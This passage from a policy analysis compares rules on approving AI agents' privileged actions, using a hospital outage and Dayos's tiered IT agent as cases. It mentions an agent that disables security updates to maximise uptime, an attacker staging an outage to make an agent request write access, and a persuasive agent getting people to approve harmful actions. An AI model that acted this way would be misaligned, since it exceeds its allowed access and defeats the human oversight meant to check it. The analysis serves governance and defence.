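IMDA illustrates the approach with Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

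1. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
2. For about 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it.
3. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions.

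The hospital's repair resembles the second tier because it fixes a broken connection and someone could reverse it. It also resembles the third because it changes a live system that patients' safety may depend on. Dayos's tiers are hard to separate in places because the first includes "access requests" and the third "permission modifications", and granting an access request normally modifies someone's permissions. A password reset is also reversible, but an attacker who obtains one can read private files before anyone reverses it.

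OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, and exploitation of people's trust in agents, such as when a persuasive agent gets someone to approve a harmful action. An owner who adds approval prompts to prevent privilege abuse may increase the risk of trust being exploited. The list is voluntary and helps owners look for weaknesses, but it doesn't set rules on who must approve a change in access.

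### Where the texts agree and conflict

| Text | Force in December 2026 | Who authorises wider access | Record and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding on US health organisations | Not specified | Record and examine activity, with no deadline |
| SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies | Roles that the organisation chooses | Log privileged functions and review privileges periodically |
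| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not applicable before 2 December 2027 | No approval for each action, but people must be able to intervene | The Act's logging duties are in other articles |
| Six-agency guidance | Voluntary | A person as well as several agents, if stakes are high | Log privilege changes and audit them regularly |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | A person, if the action is high-stakes or irreversible | Log actions and audit the human oversight |

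The texts agree most on record-keeping. Whichever text the hospital follows, it should be able to show afterwards which agent changed the settings and when. To show who authorised the change, it would also need to record the approval. Surapani and colleagues set a higher standard, under which people could trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that the action stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three.

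The guidance conflicts most sharply on how often to ask a person for approval. The six agencies recommend mandatory human approval for decision-making steps. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two people who helped write the February draft, warns that too many requests lead people to click "allow" by reflex, which undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide. The post acknowledges that standards for this problem may not exist. It mentions one emerging practice, "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance.

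Sources also disagree about who may approve an agent's request for extra permission. SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity technology, told NIST that the request should go to a person or another authorised agent. The six agencies would accept approval by agents alone only for moderate stakes.

HIPAA's technical safeguards, Article 14 and NIST's February draft don't specify how long an agent should wait when the approver doesn't answer, whom it should try next, or how to weigh the harm of leaving a system down. The six agencies set a clear default, which is to stop, but stopping doesn't restore the hospital's records.

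### Approval by a person or a repair approved in advance

The best reason to require a person's approval is that the agent may restore service in the wrong way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that disables security updates because it was told to maximise uptime and updates cause reboots. The hospital's agent could get the record system running by switching off a failing access check, and an engineer who knew why the check existed could refuse. An attacker could also have caused the outage to get the agent to request write access.

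Supporters of mandatory approval can also argue that an unanswered call is a staffing problem. The hospital could put a second engineer on call and have the agent contact a manager after five minutes without an answer. This keeps a named person responsible for the decision, but it costs money and still depends on the judgment of someone who has just woken up. Even testers who were awake and at work approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in Anthropic's experiment.

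The alternative is a pre-approved emergency action like the one described earlier for a suspected data leak. The agent could take it once, if independent monitoring confirmed the problem and nobody answered. Here the agent would restore the record system's last working settings, an action staff could test during the day and discuss with colleagues. The texts suggest further conditions. The credential would expire soon after the repair, as temporary accounts do under SP 800-53. Staff could stop the repair, in line with Article 14, and the agent couldn't write to the log, as the six agencies advise. The hospital would also have to set a deadline for review, such as noon the same day, because HIPAA doesn't set one.

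HIPAA's technical safeguards don't appear to prohibit this arrangement. SP 800-53 could accommodate it as an audited override. Article 14, if it applied, would require that someone be able to intervene, which is doubtful if everyone responsible is asleep. Singapore's framework might allow the arrangement if the hospital judged the stakes low enough. The six-agency guidance is the hardest to reconcile with the arrangement because it would keep agents away from work this risky. To follow that guidance, a hospital could use an ordinary script instead of an agent to restore the settings.

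Approving this repair in advance is better than having to choose between waking someone and leaving the system down, because the repair is narrow and the hospital can reverse it. Deleting data, changing permissions and writing freely to production should still wait for a person. If the evening's change fixed a security flaw, restoring the old settings would reopen the flaw, and an attacker might have caused the outage for that purpose. The hospital should therefore mark security changes when it makes them and block their automatic reversal. If one of these changes broke the database link, the agent should leave it in place and keep calling staff.
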